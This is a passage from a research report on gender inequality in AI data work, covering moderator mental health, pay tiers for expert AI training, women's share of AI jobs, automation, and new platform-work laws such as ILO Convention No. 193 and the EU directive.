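In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. About 24 per cent had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 17 per cent in an earlier study of students. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms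 of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but not significantly less general distress.

The sociologist Milagros Miceli told The Guardian that moderation was "comparable to any lethal industry" and that she had yet to see evidence of moderators escaping psychological harm, according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*. Spence and DeMarco's survey results suggest that some do escape it, at least for a time. Of the 46 respondents who saw distressing content daily, 16 had healthy or low distress scores. However, a single questionnaire would miss harm that appears later, and people who have become numb may not report much distress.

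Monsumi Murmu, an Indian moderator in the same Guardian story, described that numbness. At first the images came back to her at night, and her mother sat beside her. Later they stopped shocking her, though she still dreamed about them some nights. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said. The Guardian contacted eight Indian annotation and moderation companies, and only two said they offered psychological support (Stephens, 2026, *'In the end, you feel blank'*).

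Ranta collected the stories of eight African women, herself included, for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces. On her first day at Sama, the wellness rooms and counsellors impressed her. Two months after she moved to Nairobi, her sister died and she found the content unbearable. She asked for a different kind of material, but her supervisors refused because the team needed the hours. When she later had complications in pregnancy, her doctor advised 14 days off work or bed rest. She says Sama had her working from home three days later.

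### Whether women suffer more harm

None of this research establishes whether women see more disturbing content than men or suffer more from it. Ranta wrote only about women, the Indian reports focus on women, and Equidem's summary does not report men and women separately. Spence and DeMarco adjusted their results for sex but did not report whether it made a difference. Only 47 of their respondents were women. If women saw distressing content as often as the whole group did, about 14 saw it daily, which is too few to detect any but a large difference.

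In an earlier survey by the same researchers, men were a minority of the respondents and 35 per cent of moderators had moderate to severe distress. Those respondents were also older, had been in the job longer and lived mostly in Europe, and they had volunteered for an anonymous online survey, which may have attracted people in distress. The higher figure therefore cannot be attributed simply to the larger share of women.

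Some harms fall on women in particular. Ranta, for example, had to choose between bed rest during pregnancy and the hours her employer demanded. Sexual harassment at work may also affect more women than men, although Equidem does not say in its summary who experienced it. Companies could compare exposure by counting the hours women and men spend on each kind of material, and compare harm by giving everyone the same mental health questionnaire before they start the job and at intervals afterwards.

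Moderators' protection also depends on how a company buys the work. On an open microtask platform, a worker could skip a disturbing task and lose only the pay, whereas Ranta, as an employee, could not get her supervisors to move her. But crowd workers have no on-site counsellor. A woman who hides the work from her family may also have nobody at home to sit with her at night, as Murmu's mother sat with Murmu.

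## Expert AI training and the pay gap between tiers

The best-paid data work now goes to people with professional knowledge, and the advertised rates for it are several times those for basic labelling. If fewer women than men get this work, women will earn less on average even where vendors pay everyone the same for the same task. Advertised rates are easy to find, but there is little data on who gets the work.

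### From labels to grading criteria

Simple labels, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, require little judgement. Chatbots needed more than such labels, so workers wrote sample replies and rated the chatbot's own. According to 科技迷M, models trained on these ratings became good at sounding clever without becoming reliable, and people in the industry began to fear that progress would stall. Oxford Economics adds that developers had already collected vast amounts of public text, so they had to look for better data rather than more.

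In software, a model can attempt thousands of problems and learn from automatic checks of whether its code works. In law or advertising, developers need a substitute for those checks, so experts write grading criteria. A lawyer might specify that a good reply to a tenant gives the correct notice period and doesn't promise that the tenant will win. Another model can then grade each attempt against these criteria. Criteria that take a lawyer a few hours to write can be used to grade thousands of attempts, which helps explain why developers pay more for this work than for labeling.

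AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria, according to 科技迷M. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiter that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It switched to training data after many AI developers asked it to find professionals.

### How projects select experts

*Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project to evaluate Russian-language models, chose experts with a relevant degree, practical experience in their field and familiarity with language models. The experts included screenwriters, journalists, university lecturers and lawyers. The project then trained them on good, bad and borderline examples.

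Commercial vendors look for similar people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms recruiting coders, lawyers, investment bankers, media producers and journalists, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. Many applicants face tests or an AI interview, and nobody appears to have published a check of whether those interviews treat women and men alike.

Some of these requirements could exclude more women than men. A woman who left her profession to raise children may have the degree but too little recent experience. The effect of requiring familiarity with AI depends on what the vendor counts as familiarity. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) cites an American survey in which 17 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men used generative AI for work in 2025. But by February 2026, 47 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men had used a chatbot, so a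 vendor that required only that would exclude women at only a slightly higher rate than men.

### Advertised pay

The newest pay figures come from AITraining.jobs, a job board that gathers listings from the vendors' own sites. Its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms, and gave $35 to $150 as the typical range.

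*The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs compares platforms' pay by field, using listings from 7 November to 4 December 2026. The table shows the median hourly rate on the highest- and lowest-paying platforms in each field.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
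| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

The choice of platform can affect pay more than the profession does. A lawyer on the lowest-paying platform for law would earn less per hour than a programmer on the lowest-paying one for software, although the top rate for law is higher. Location explains some of the spread, because these figures cover roles in every country. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The median for these roles was $90 an hour in maths and science, and the same in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave.

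Advertised rates don't show what workers earn, because they leave out how many hours a worker gets, how long she spends on unpaid screening, and whether the project will stop without warning. The job board counts roles rather than people, so an advertisement for one cardiologist may carry as much weight as one for 500 generalists. It also has a commercial interest in this market, since it offers to find experts for AI companies.

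Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If it pays that much every day of the week, the average contractor receives about $930 a week, or just under 19 hours of work at $50 an hour. The same average could result from a few people working long weeks at $150 an hour and many others earning almost nothing.

The $15 median in the Communications Workers of America's survey is less than a third of the advertised median on the job board. The two figures do not cover the same jobs, because the survey also included people doing basic rating work.

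### How unequal access creates a pay gap

Take an invented platform where lower-tier work pays $10 an hour and upper-tier work pays $60. If 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men reach the upper tier, and everyone works the same hours, the averages are:

- Women: (0.2 × $60) + (0.8 × $10) = $20 an hour.
- Men: (0.4 × $60) + (0.6 × $10) = $30 an hour.

Women earn a third less than men on average, although women and men in the same tier earn exactly the same. The gap in dollars depends on two differences:

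Gap = (men's share in upper tier − women's share in upper tier) × (upper-tier rate − lower-tier rate)

Here the gap in average pay is 0.2 × $50, or $10. Higher rates for experts can therefore widen the gender gap even if access becomes no more unequal. If upper-tier pay doubled to $120 and nothing else changed, women would average $32 and men $54, and the gap would grow from 33 to 41 per cent of men's average pay.

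A shortage of expert work has the opposite effect on income. If upper-tier workers got only 10 hours a week at the original $60, while lower-tier workers got 30 hours at $10, they would earn $600 and $300 a week. Average weekly income would be $360 for women and $420 for men, a gap of 14 per cent, which is less than half the original gap in hourly pay.

### Who does expert data work

In October 2025, Oxford Economics ran the largest recent survey of American annotators, covering workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Of the 914 responses it kept, 58 per cent came from women and 39 per cent from men. Among respondents, 84 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and about four in ten had a master's degree or doctorate.

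The sampling was better than in most surveys of data workers. Oxford Economics emailed a randomly selected set of annotators, whereas many earlier surveys posted a paid task or relied on social media. But participation was voluntary, and the published results do not include the number of people emailed or the response rate. If women were about one and a half times as likely as men to reply, a workforce with equal numbers of women and men would produce the same gender split. Scale AI funded the survey and was consulted on the questions, which is some reason to be cautious about the favourable findings on job satisfaction and careers. Its involvement is less likely to have affected the gender split.

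The survey doesn't report pay by gender or which projects women and men worked on, so a woman in the sample could have been writing medical criteria for high pay or checking general answers for low pay. Outlier does offer a good deal of work outside technical fields. Of all respondents, 21 per cent contributed most to language projects and 18 per cent to creative writing, compared with 5 per cent to mathematics and 4 per cent to coding.

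About nine in ten women and a similar share of men said flexibility had drawn them to the work. Of those, 62 per cent of women and 49 per cent of men valued being available for their families. More men (83 per cent) than women (73 per cent) valued fitting the work around another job or their studies. A woman who chooses annotation because she has to be at home may find it harder to turn down a low rate than a man who already has a salary.

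Smaller studies also found many women in expert roles that draw on writing or teaching. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 28 expert writers, 16 of them women. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 21 of the 35 annotators were women, and most of the annotators had teaching experience. The researchers had recruited seven of the 14 men separately to improve the gender balance, and women made up three-quarters of the other annotators. Each annotator received £9 for the survey, which was Prolific's recommended rate rather than a higher rate for experts.

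Outside the United States, men seem to do more of the data work. The sample in *Data Work in Egypt* was mostly male, and 60 per cent of respondents had a bachelor of science or a technical degree. *Ghostcrafting AI* covers 34 participants in Bangladesh, who could have more than one role. Women were 4 of the 10 participants who did content writing or translation and none of the 14 web developers. These samples are too small or too local to determine women's share of expert AI training worldwide.

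### Women's share of AI technical jobs

The widest documented gap in access is between data annotation and the technical jobs inside AI companies. Women made up 26 per cent of people hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 50 per cent of hires into other occupations, according to LinkedIn. The table adds pay figures from two articles that used LinkedIn's data, Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) and Burleigh's *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (2026).

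| Job in the United States | Women's share | Typical listed pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data annotator | About 50% | $51,000 |
| Non-AI jobs overall | 50% | $80,000 |
| AI jobs overall | 26% | $177,000 |
| Member of technical staff | 18% | $223,000 (Axios) or $245,000 (Burleigh) |
| Head of AI | 20% | $236,000 |
| Director of AI | 26% | $300,000 |

A member of technical staff at an AI laboratory typically combines research with software engineering. Women's share of this job fell from 23 per cent in 2021 to 19 per cent in May 2026, according to WomenTech Network. Women hold about 24 per cent of AI engineering positions, based on the figure for men in *Are women missing out on tech jobs?* (Bowman, 2026).

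LinkedIn took the hiring figures from members' profiles and the pay figures from job advertisements, so the table can't show whether women earn less than men in the same job. Across AI occupations, median listed pay was about $45,000 higher for every 10-percentage-point rise in men's share. But occupations with more men may also require more technical training, and over 95 per cent of people in several of the best-paid occupations have a degree.

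Other estimates of women's share are higher because they count different groups. WomenTech Network cites 34.3 per cent for AI professionals on LinkedIn in the United States in 2025, which includes people already in the field as well as new hires. It also cites an OECD estimate of 35 per cent for selected member countries in 2018 to 2020, based on a model of skills and occupations. The difference between 34 and 26 per cent therefore does not show that women are leaving AI. On all of these measures, women hold a much smaller share of AI jobs than of other jobs.

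Many annotators hope to move into the higher-paid tier. In the Oxford Economics survey, half of respondents expected to be working in AI, computer science or a related field within five to ten years. Nobody has tracked how many of them succeed, or whether men succeed more often than women.

### Whether expert work helps women

Expert platform work could give women well-paid jobs they can do from home. AITraining.jobs lists 96 per cent of its roles as remote, and the highest platform median for pay is greater in both medicine and law than in software. Developers also need writers, teachers and linguists, and the Outlier survey and the smaller studies include women from these fields who have found expert work in the United States.

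However, a high rate for a field doesn't mean most women in it receive that rate. The board combines medicine with nursing, and a vendor may reserve its best offers for specialist doctors. Language skills are also less scarce than medical ones. For roles in English, platform medians range from $12 to $160 an hour.

Women are less common in some of the technical fields that pay well. In 2024, they received 51 of the 295 American doctorates in AI research, or 17 per cent. Women on the French microtask platform also had fewer contacts in technology than the men, so women may hear about fewer openings if vendors fill projects through professional networks.

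Mushro argues that Latin American women have unequal access to higher-skilled annotation, but a survey of 30 people can't establish this. Location may be a bigger obstacle for many women there, because only 18 per cent of the roles on the job board are open worldwide. Qualified women and men in Caracas are both unable to apply for most of these jobs.

For American women, the evidence fits unequal access to the best projects better than exclusion from expert work altogether. To test this, researchers would need vendors to publish how many women and men apply, pass the screening and receive an offer in each field, along with their hours and pay. Without applicant numbers, researchers can't tell whether a project has few women because the screening test is biased or because few women work in that profession.

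### Whether automation has hit women's work harder

Generative AI has reduced demand for some of the freelance work in which women are concentrated. Over two years, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that compared translators with web developers between May 2022 and October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average. Women outnumbered men in both writing and translation in the 2017 Upwork data, so these losses probably affected more women than men.

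Men's work has suffered too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a finding by Demirci and colleagues that postings for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell by 21 per cent relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. That figure combines writing, a field with many women, and coding, a field with many men. In coding, the effect may depend on experience. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research that found demand rose for skilled workers in jobs such as machine learning programming but fell for beginners. Women trying to enter these fields could therefore face fewer openings just as pay at the top improves.

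In *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work*, a small study of individual freelancers, women's median monthly income on Upwork fell from $900 in the first survey round, in 2019, to $100 in the fifth, but men's fell further. Factors other than AI also changed in those years. Among young Americans in entry-level jobs, women have fallen behind men, but researchers from Stanford and the payroll company ADP do not think AI is the main cause (Fortune, 2026).

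Forecasts generally put women at greater risk. WomenTech Network cites a Brookings estimate that 36 per cent of American women and 25 per cent of men work in occupations where generative AI could save at least half the time tasks take. These figures measure exposure, not job losses, because an employer may use the saved time to get more work from the same person.

No study appears to have measured whether women have lost more data work than men to the automation of simple labelling. Women are about half of American annotators on LinkedIn, so they would account for about half of the job losses if the cuts fell evenly. They could still suffer more than men if they found it harder to move up to expert projects.

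Automation in other fields may also lower what experts earn. Bianet describes underemployed writers moving into AI training, as Katya did. As more writers, many of them women, compete for language projects, vendors can fill those projects at lower rates.

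## Laws, standards and changes to platform design

A law or platform rule can narrow a pay gap only if it changes the cause of the gap. A ban on discrimination does little for a woman who earns less because she is paid by the task and not for time lost to interruptions. The newest laws on platform work deal mainly with employment status, automated decisions and closed accounts, so they do more for women who lose work without explanation than for women who work more slowly because they are caring for someone.

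### Convention No. 193

On 12 June 2026, governments, employers and workers at the ILO's International Labour Conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It is the first global treaty on platform work, and it covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). It applies to self-employed people as well as employees. It probably doesn't cover moderators employed in an outsourcing firm's office, unless the firm supplies their work to a platform.

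The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform economy?* It comes into force 12 months after two countries have ratified it, according to the Indian current affairs site Namma KPSC. None appears to have ratified it yet, so it can't take effect before December 2027. In September, unions in Mauritius were still urging their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The United States voted against the Convention, and the law firm Littler considers American ratification unlikely in its briefing *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. Negotiators had also planned a Recommendation, a non-binding guide to putting the Convention into practice, but ran out of time to finish it.

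The table summarises the articles most relevant to women in data work, using the text that De Stefano (2026) quotes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations.

| Article | What a ratifying country must do | Main limit for women in data work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 17 | Act to eliminate discrimination, and prohibit account closures on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | A worker may not know why she lost her account |
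| 6 | Protect all platform workers from violence and harassment, including online and by clients | Many data workers never deal with a client |
| 9 | Ensure that employment status depends mainly on the facts of the work | Genuinely self-employed women gain nothing from it |
| 10 | Ensure full and timely payment, and at least the minimum wage for employees | For the self-employed, the country need only consider a minimum |
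| 11 | Require clear information about pay and deductions | A woman learns about her own pay, not men's |
| 12 | Give access to social security on terms no worse than for others with the same employment status | Self-employed women may have no maternity pay to begin with |
| 13 to 15 | Require platforms to disclose automated systems, use them responsibly, and explain and review certain decisions | The right to an explanation covers only automated decisions |

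No article of the ILO's new convention on platform work deals expressly with equal pay, maternity or care. Before the negotiations ended, WIEGO, a network that supports women in informal work, published the statement *No Worker Left Behind* (2026), which called for a commitment to gender equality throughout the treaty. In *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion*, Hiriyur (2026), a delegate in the workers' group, writes that the final text largely omits specific protection for women. She argues that debate about platforms concentrates on driving and delivery, where most workers are men, and neglects work done in homes, including data work.

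Women still have some claim to equal pay despite the omission, because Article 3 refers to the ILO's existing principle against discrimination at work, which includes equal pay for work of equal value. Ruwan Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, goes further, arguing that Article 14, on responsible use of automated systems, will oblige platforms to ensure that automated pay does not enable a gender pay gap. That reading is optimistic because the article does not mention pay gaps. It also concerns automated systems, whereas on Mechanical Turk women earned less per hour even though requesters set the rewards themselves and offered everyone the same amount for a task.

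Article 10's minimum wage rule protects women who label data only if they are employees, but most platforms treat them as contractors, and a country can consider a minimum for contractors and then decide against it. The Convention also does not directly address pay for waiting time. Subasinghe argues that older ILO treaties fill this gap, because they count the time an employee spends at an employer's disposal as working time. That description fits a driver logged in to receive trips fairly well, but it fits less well for someone who checks a task list between chores and may ignore the tasks she finds.

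Article 15 entitles workers to a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work. It also entitles them to a review, "as appropriate", when an automated decision closes their account or withholds money due to them. A person must have some involvement in the review. De Stefano reads this as a right to have someone reconsider the facts, since a second automated check could repeat the first one's mistake. But a human reviewer's rejection of a set of labels is not an automated decision. And if the contract makes payment depend on approval, the platform can argue that no money was due.

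### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member countries to presume that a person is an employee where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. A platform that disputes this has to prove otherwise. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

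The legal presumption of employment could help women on vendor-run platforms gain a minimum wage, sick pay and maternity rights. A vendor that sets pay, tracks time and caps weekly hours, as Mercor does, looks more like an employer than a marketplace where freelancers set their own rates. But the presumption applies only in legal or administrative proceedings, so a worker, her representatives or an authority has to start a case. National law also decides what counts as direction and control.

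The directive's rules on automated management cover self-employed people too, and several of them apply to stages where nobody has checked whether women and men get equal treatment:

- Before recruitment starts, a platform must tell applicants about any automated systems it will use to assess them. It may not use such systems to process data on their emotional or psychological state, which limits what an AI interviewer can judge.
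- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment at work. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to prevent it, such as changing the system or no longer using it.
- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons.

The evaluation is the closest thing in either law to an audit by gender, and workers can ask to see it. It might show that a matching system sends women to worse-paid projects, but it is less likely to show that women earn less per hour at the same piece rate, because that gap can arise without an automated decision about any individual.

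Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the directive, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken the protection workers already have.

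EU countries that are late in writing a directive into national law risk fines. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers. But a fine paid to the EU does not compensate a worker who lost her platform account in the meantime, and a directive generally creates duties for private companies only once national law includes them.

#### Data workers outside the EU

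As Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive* points out, the directive covers remote microtasks, but only when people do them in the EU. The customer's location doesn't matter. A woman in Madrid who grades answers for an American vendor is covered, provided Spain passes the necessary law, but a woman in Nairobi or Caracas who labels images for a company in Berlin is not.

The EU directive leaves out most of the women in this report's evidence from Africa, Asia and Latin America, as well as American annotators. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), platforms must now declare work to the country where people do it. This may help EU governments find home-based workers who rarely appear in their records, but it will not identify those further down a supply chain abroad.

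Convention No. 193 could eventually cover women who do AI data work on platforms, because a ratifying country must apply it to people who work on its territory and to platforms that operate there. A labeller in Kenya would be most surely covered if Kenya ratified it, though enforcing her rights against a foreign vendor might still be expensive. Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" apply, but governments may take into account the contract, which the vendor writes.

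### Equal pay law for the self-employed

Equal pay law normally lets a woman compare her pay with that of a man who does equal work for the same employer. A woman who freelances for many clients can rarely find such a man. Suppose she edits text for ten clients at $30 an hour, and a man with the same skills edits for ten other clients at $35. No client has paid her less than him, and no single client could close the gap by changing its rates. The marketplace deals with both freelancers and all their clients, but it did not set either rate.

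The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Allonby case of 2004. A British college had ended a lecturer's contract and taken her back through an agency as a self-employed teacher. The court held that the label "self-employed" did not by itself defeat her equal pay claim. But it also held that she could not compare her pay with that of a man the college employed, because no single body was responsible for the pay of both.

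An equal pay claim is more promising against a vendor-run platform, because the vendor sets the rates for both women and men. If Outlier paid a woman less than a man for equal work on the same project, the comparison would be straightforward, but she would still have to show that the law treated her as a worker and find out what he earned.

The EU treaty's rule on equal pay requires piece rates for the same work to use the same unit of measurement. Paying everyone 10 cents per image meets this requirement even if women earn less per hour. A woman might still claim indirect discrimination, which in many countries includes neutral rules that put women at a particular disadvantage without good reason. The platform would probably reply that paying for output is a legitimate business choice.

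A 2020 court ruling in Bologna offers some precedent for challenging a rule that treats everyone identically. As Simet and Bacciarelli describe, the court ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, because it cut their access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. A ranking that moves a data worker down the queue whenever she stops to look after a child raises a comparable question, but the Bologna ruling did not concern gender or piece rates.

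Information about other people's pay would make any of these claims easier. From June 2026, EU rules were due to require employers to publish salary ranges and let workers request pay data on colleagues who do equivalent work. Euronews' *Which EU countries fight pay gaps* (2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia, Malta and Lithuania fully adopted these rules on time, though it also lists Malta among the countries that did so partially. The rules apply to employers, so a contractor may first have to win employee status. Only Italy, Slovakia and Lithuania met both this deadline and the one for the platform work rules, so a woman on a data platform is most likely to be able to use both sets of rules there.

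### Changing how platforms pay and assign work

Platforms could act on many of these problems without waiting for a law. Few of the proposed changes have been properly tested, and most of the existing tests were done outside commercial data work.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pay floor based on each worker's time | Interruptions and slower work under a piece rate | Tested on a freelance marketplace, but not for its effect on the gender gap in data work |
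| Paid tests and training | Unpaid hours before a project begins | Some vendors already pay; no comparison by gender |
| Tasks that workers can pause or reserve | Lost rhythm, expired tasks and well-paid places that fill quickly | Proposed |
| Information about usual rates | Women asking for less | A salary prompt closed the gap in requests on a job site |
| Work at home, alongside childcare | Women who cannot take office jobs | Randomised trial in Kolkata raised take-up |
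| Pay reporting by gender | Gaps that nobody outside the company can see | Proposed for data platforms |
| Appeals with a human reviewer | Mistaken suspensions and rejections | Required by the EU directive; effect on women unknown |

#### Pay floors

How a platform measures time determines whether a pay floor narrows the gender gap. If requesters had to raise the reward until a man working at men's average speed on Mechanical Turk earned $7.25 an hour, a woman working at women's average speed would earn $6.28. Both would earn much more than before, but she would still earn 13 per cent less than he would, because a higher piece rate raises everyone's pay by the same proportion.

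If the platform instead tops up each worker's pay to $7.25 an hour for the time they actually worked, the average woman and the average man both earn $7.25 an hour, with no gap between them. Faster workers can still earn more through the piece rate.

This second kind of floor requires the platform to record active time accurately, which means closer monitoring. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, women gave up more pay than men to avoid being monitored. A vendor that has to pay for slow work also has a reason to drop slow workers. Unless the floor also limits removing workers for being slow, it could narrow the gap in hourly pay but create one in access to work.

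Governments have begun to set minimum pay for some platform workers who are not employees, and Subasinghe cites Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia as examples. These schemes show that it is legally possible to set minimum pay for workers without employee status. However, they mostly cover driving and delivery, so they do not show how a minimum would affect women's pay for labelling images.

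#### Paid qualification

Paying workers for tests and training would help most where women get fewer hours than men once a project begins. If a vendor paid for that time at the project's hourly rate, workers would earn the same per hour overall, however much work they got afterwards.

Vendors may respond by inviting fewer people to qualify, and might then rely more on CVs to choose them, which could count against women returning to work after years of caregiving. A modest fixed payment for everyone who completes a test would cost less and keep the test open to more applicants, although it would not fully compensate people who take longer.

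#### Pausing and reserving tasks

A pause button would stop a task's timer while a worker answers the door or feeds a baby, so the task would not expire. It would not restore the rhythm she loses by stopping, and on Mechanical Turk that loss seems to have mattered more than the lost time. Letting her reserve the rest of a batch might help her regain that rhythm, since she could return to familiar work instead of learning a new task.

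Working patterns accounted for only about half of the pay gap in Adams-Prassl's records, so the other half might have remained even with a perfect remedy for interruptions. A platform could measure the benefit by giving the option to a random half of its workers and comparing the pay gaps in the two groups.

Reserving places for women would address the problem of well-paid tasks that fill before women see them. Litman and colleagues proposed reserving half the places, which would require the platform to know workers' gender and could conflict with discrimination law in some countries. A lottery among everyone who signs up within a set period, for example six hours, would avoid both difficulties. It would also help men who can't watch a screen all day. However, it would delay the work, and developers often pay vendors to deliver quickly.

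#### Reporting and appeals

A useful report would give average pay for women and men alongside figures on applications, offers and closed accounts, because averages alone would not show who reached the better-paid projects. It would also divide pay by all the hours the vendor required, including tests. Vendors that check identity documents could compile most of these figures, but they would need workers' consent or another legal basis to use the data, and figures for small projects might identify individual workers.

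If platforms published their gender pay gaps, workers and researchers could see whether a change in pay rules or screening had worked, which they can't tell from advertised rates. Publication alone would not close the gaps.

Appeals could reverse a fair number of mistaken suspensions. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third had lost access to an account through an automated decision, and the platform later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. The respondents were not primarily data workers, and the summary by Simet and Bacciarelli does not report results separately for women and men. Women seem more likely than men to rely on a single platform, so a quick appeal would probably help them more, provided that the platform reimburses pay lost during a mistaken suspension.

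### Worker organisations and public ratings

Platform workers have won most of their documented legal victories in driving and delivery. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for Glovo were employees, and the authorities are now seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the company. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

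Data workers find it harder to organise, partly because they work alone and may not know who else is on a project. The EU directive requires platforms to give workers a private channel for contacting one another. Most women in the Toloka survey wanted more contact with other workers. A channel that does not require attending meetings would help women with short, scattered working hours, but they would still have less time than others to run a campaign.

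Workers' organisations can also neglect women when most of their members are men. Hiriyur quotes Carina Mineia, who leads a drivers' union in southern Brazil, as saying that women are a minority in her trade and that their particular needs are easily ignored. A union of data labellers might negotiate a higher piece rate, which would help everyone, but never ask for pauses or maternity pay.

Public ratings also put pressure on companies. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and its management standard includes protection against discrimination. A company can improve its score by adopting a policy, which is faster than waiting for legislation. But a platform could guarantee the minimum wage, ban discrimination and still have a large gender pay gap above that minimum. Scores would be more informative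 about women if Fairwork could compare their actual pay and hours with men's.

### Whether higher costs would reduce access to work

The main objection to these remedies is that they make data work more expensive. Developers might then buy less of it, move it to countries with weaker rules, or replace it with automated labelling. Women who can work only from home would have the most to lose. In the Kolkata experiment, far more women took up home-based work than an office job, so many of them would probably not have taken a job outside the home if they had lost the home-based one.

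The best direct evidence on pay floors comes from an experiment by the economist John Horton, who randomly assigned minimum hourly rates to clients on an online freelance marketplace. Clients who faced a minimum were slightly less likely to hire anyone. Those who did hire paid more per hour but bought substantially fewer hours, partly because they picked more productive workers who finished sooner. A pay floor could therefore help women who already have strong records and shut out beginners, including women returning to paid work after years of caregiving. The experiment took place before the boom in AI training work, and it studied hourly freelance projects, which differ from microtasks.

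Expert AI training can probably absorb higher costs more easily. Mercor's contractors receive an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of its revenue, so a 10 per cent pay rise would add 6 to 7 per cent to the developer's bill if Mercor passed on the whole cost. Vendors also advertise widely different rates for similar expertise, which suggests that some developers could pay more.

Basic labelling is more likely to lose work if a minimum wage is imposed. The median worker on Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour, and a minimum of $7.25 would have more than tripled that. Some requesters were paying well below what the work was worth to them, but others would surely have stopped posting tasks. Today requesters could also send the work abroad or use a model to do it.

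Sama's closure in Kenya shows how hard it is to judge from one case the risk that enforcing workers' rights will lead to job losses. The company blamed lawsuits, but it had already lost its contract with Meta, and a firm that depends so heavily on one customer may close whatever its legal costs.
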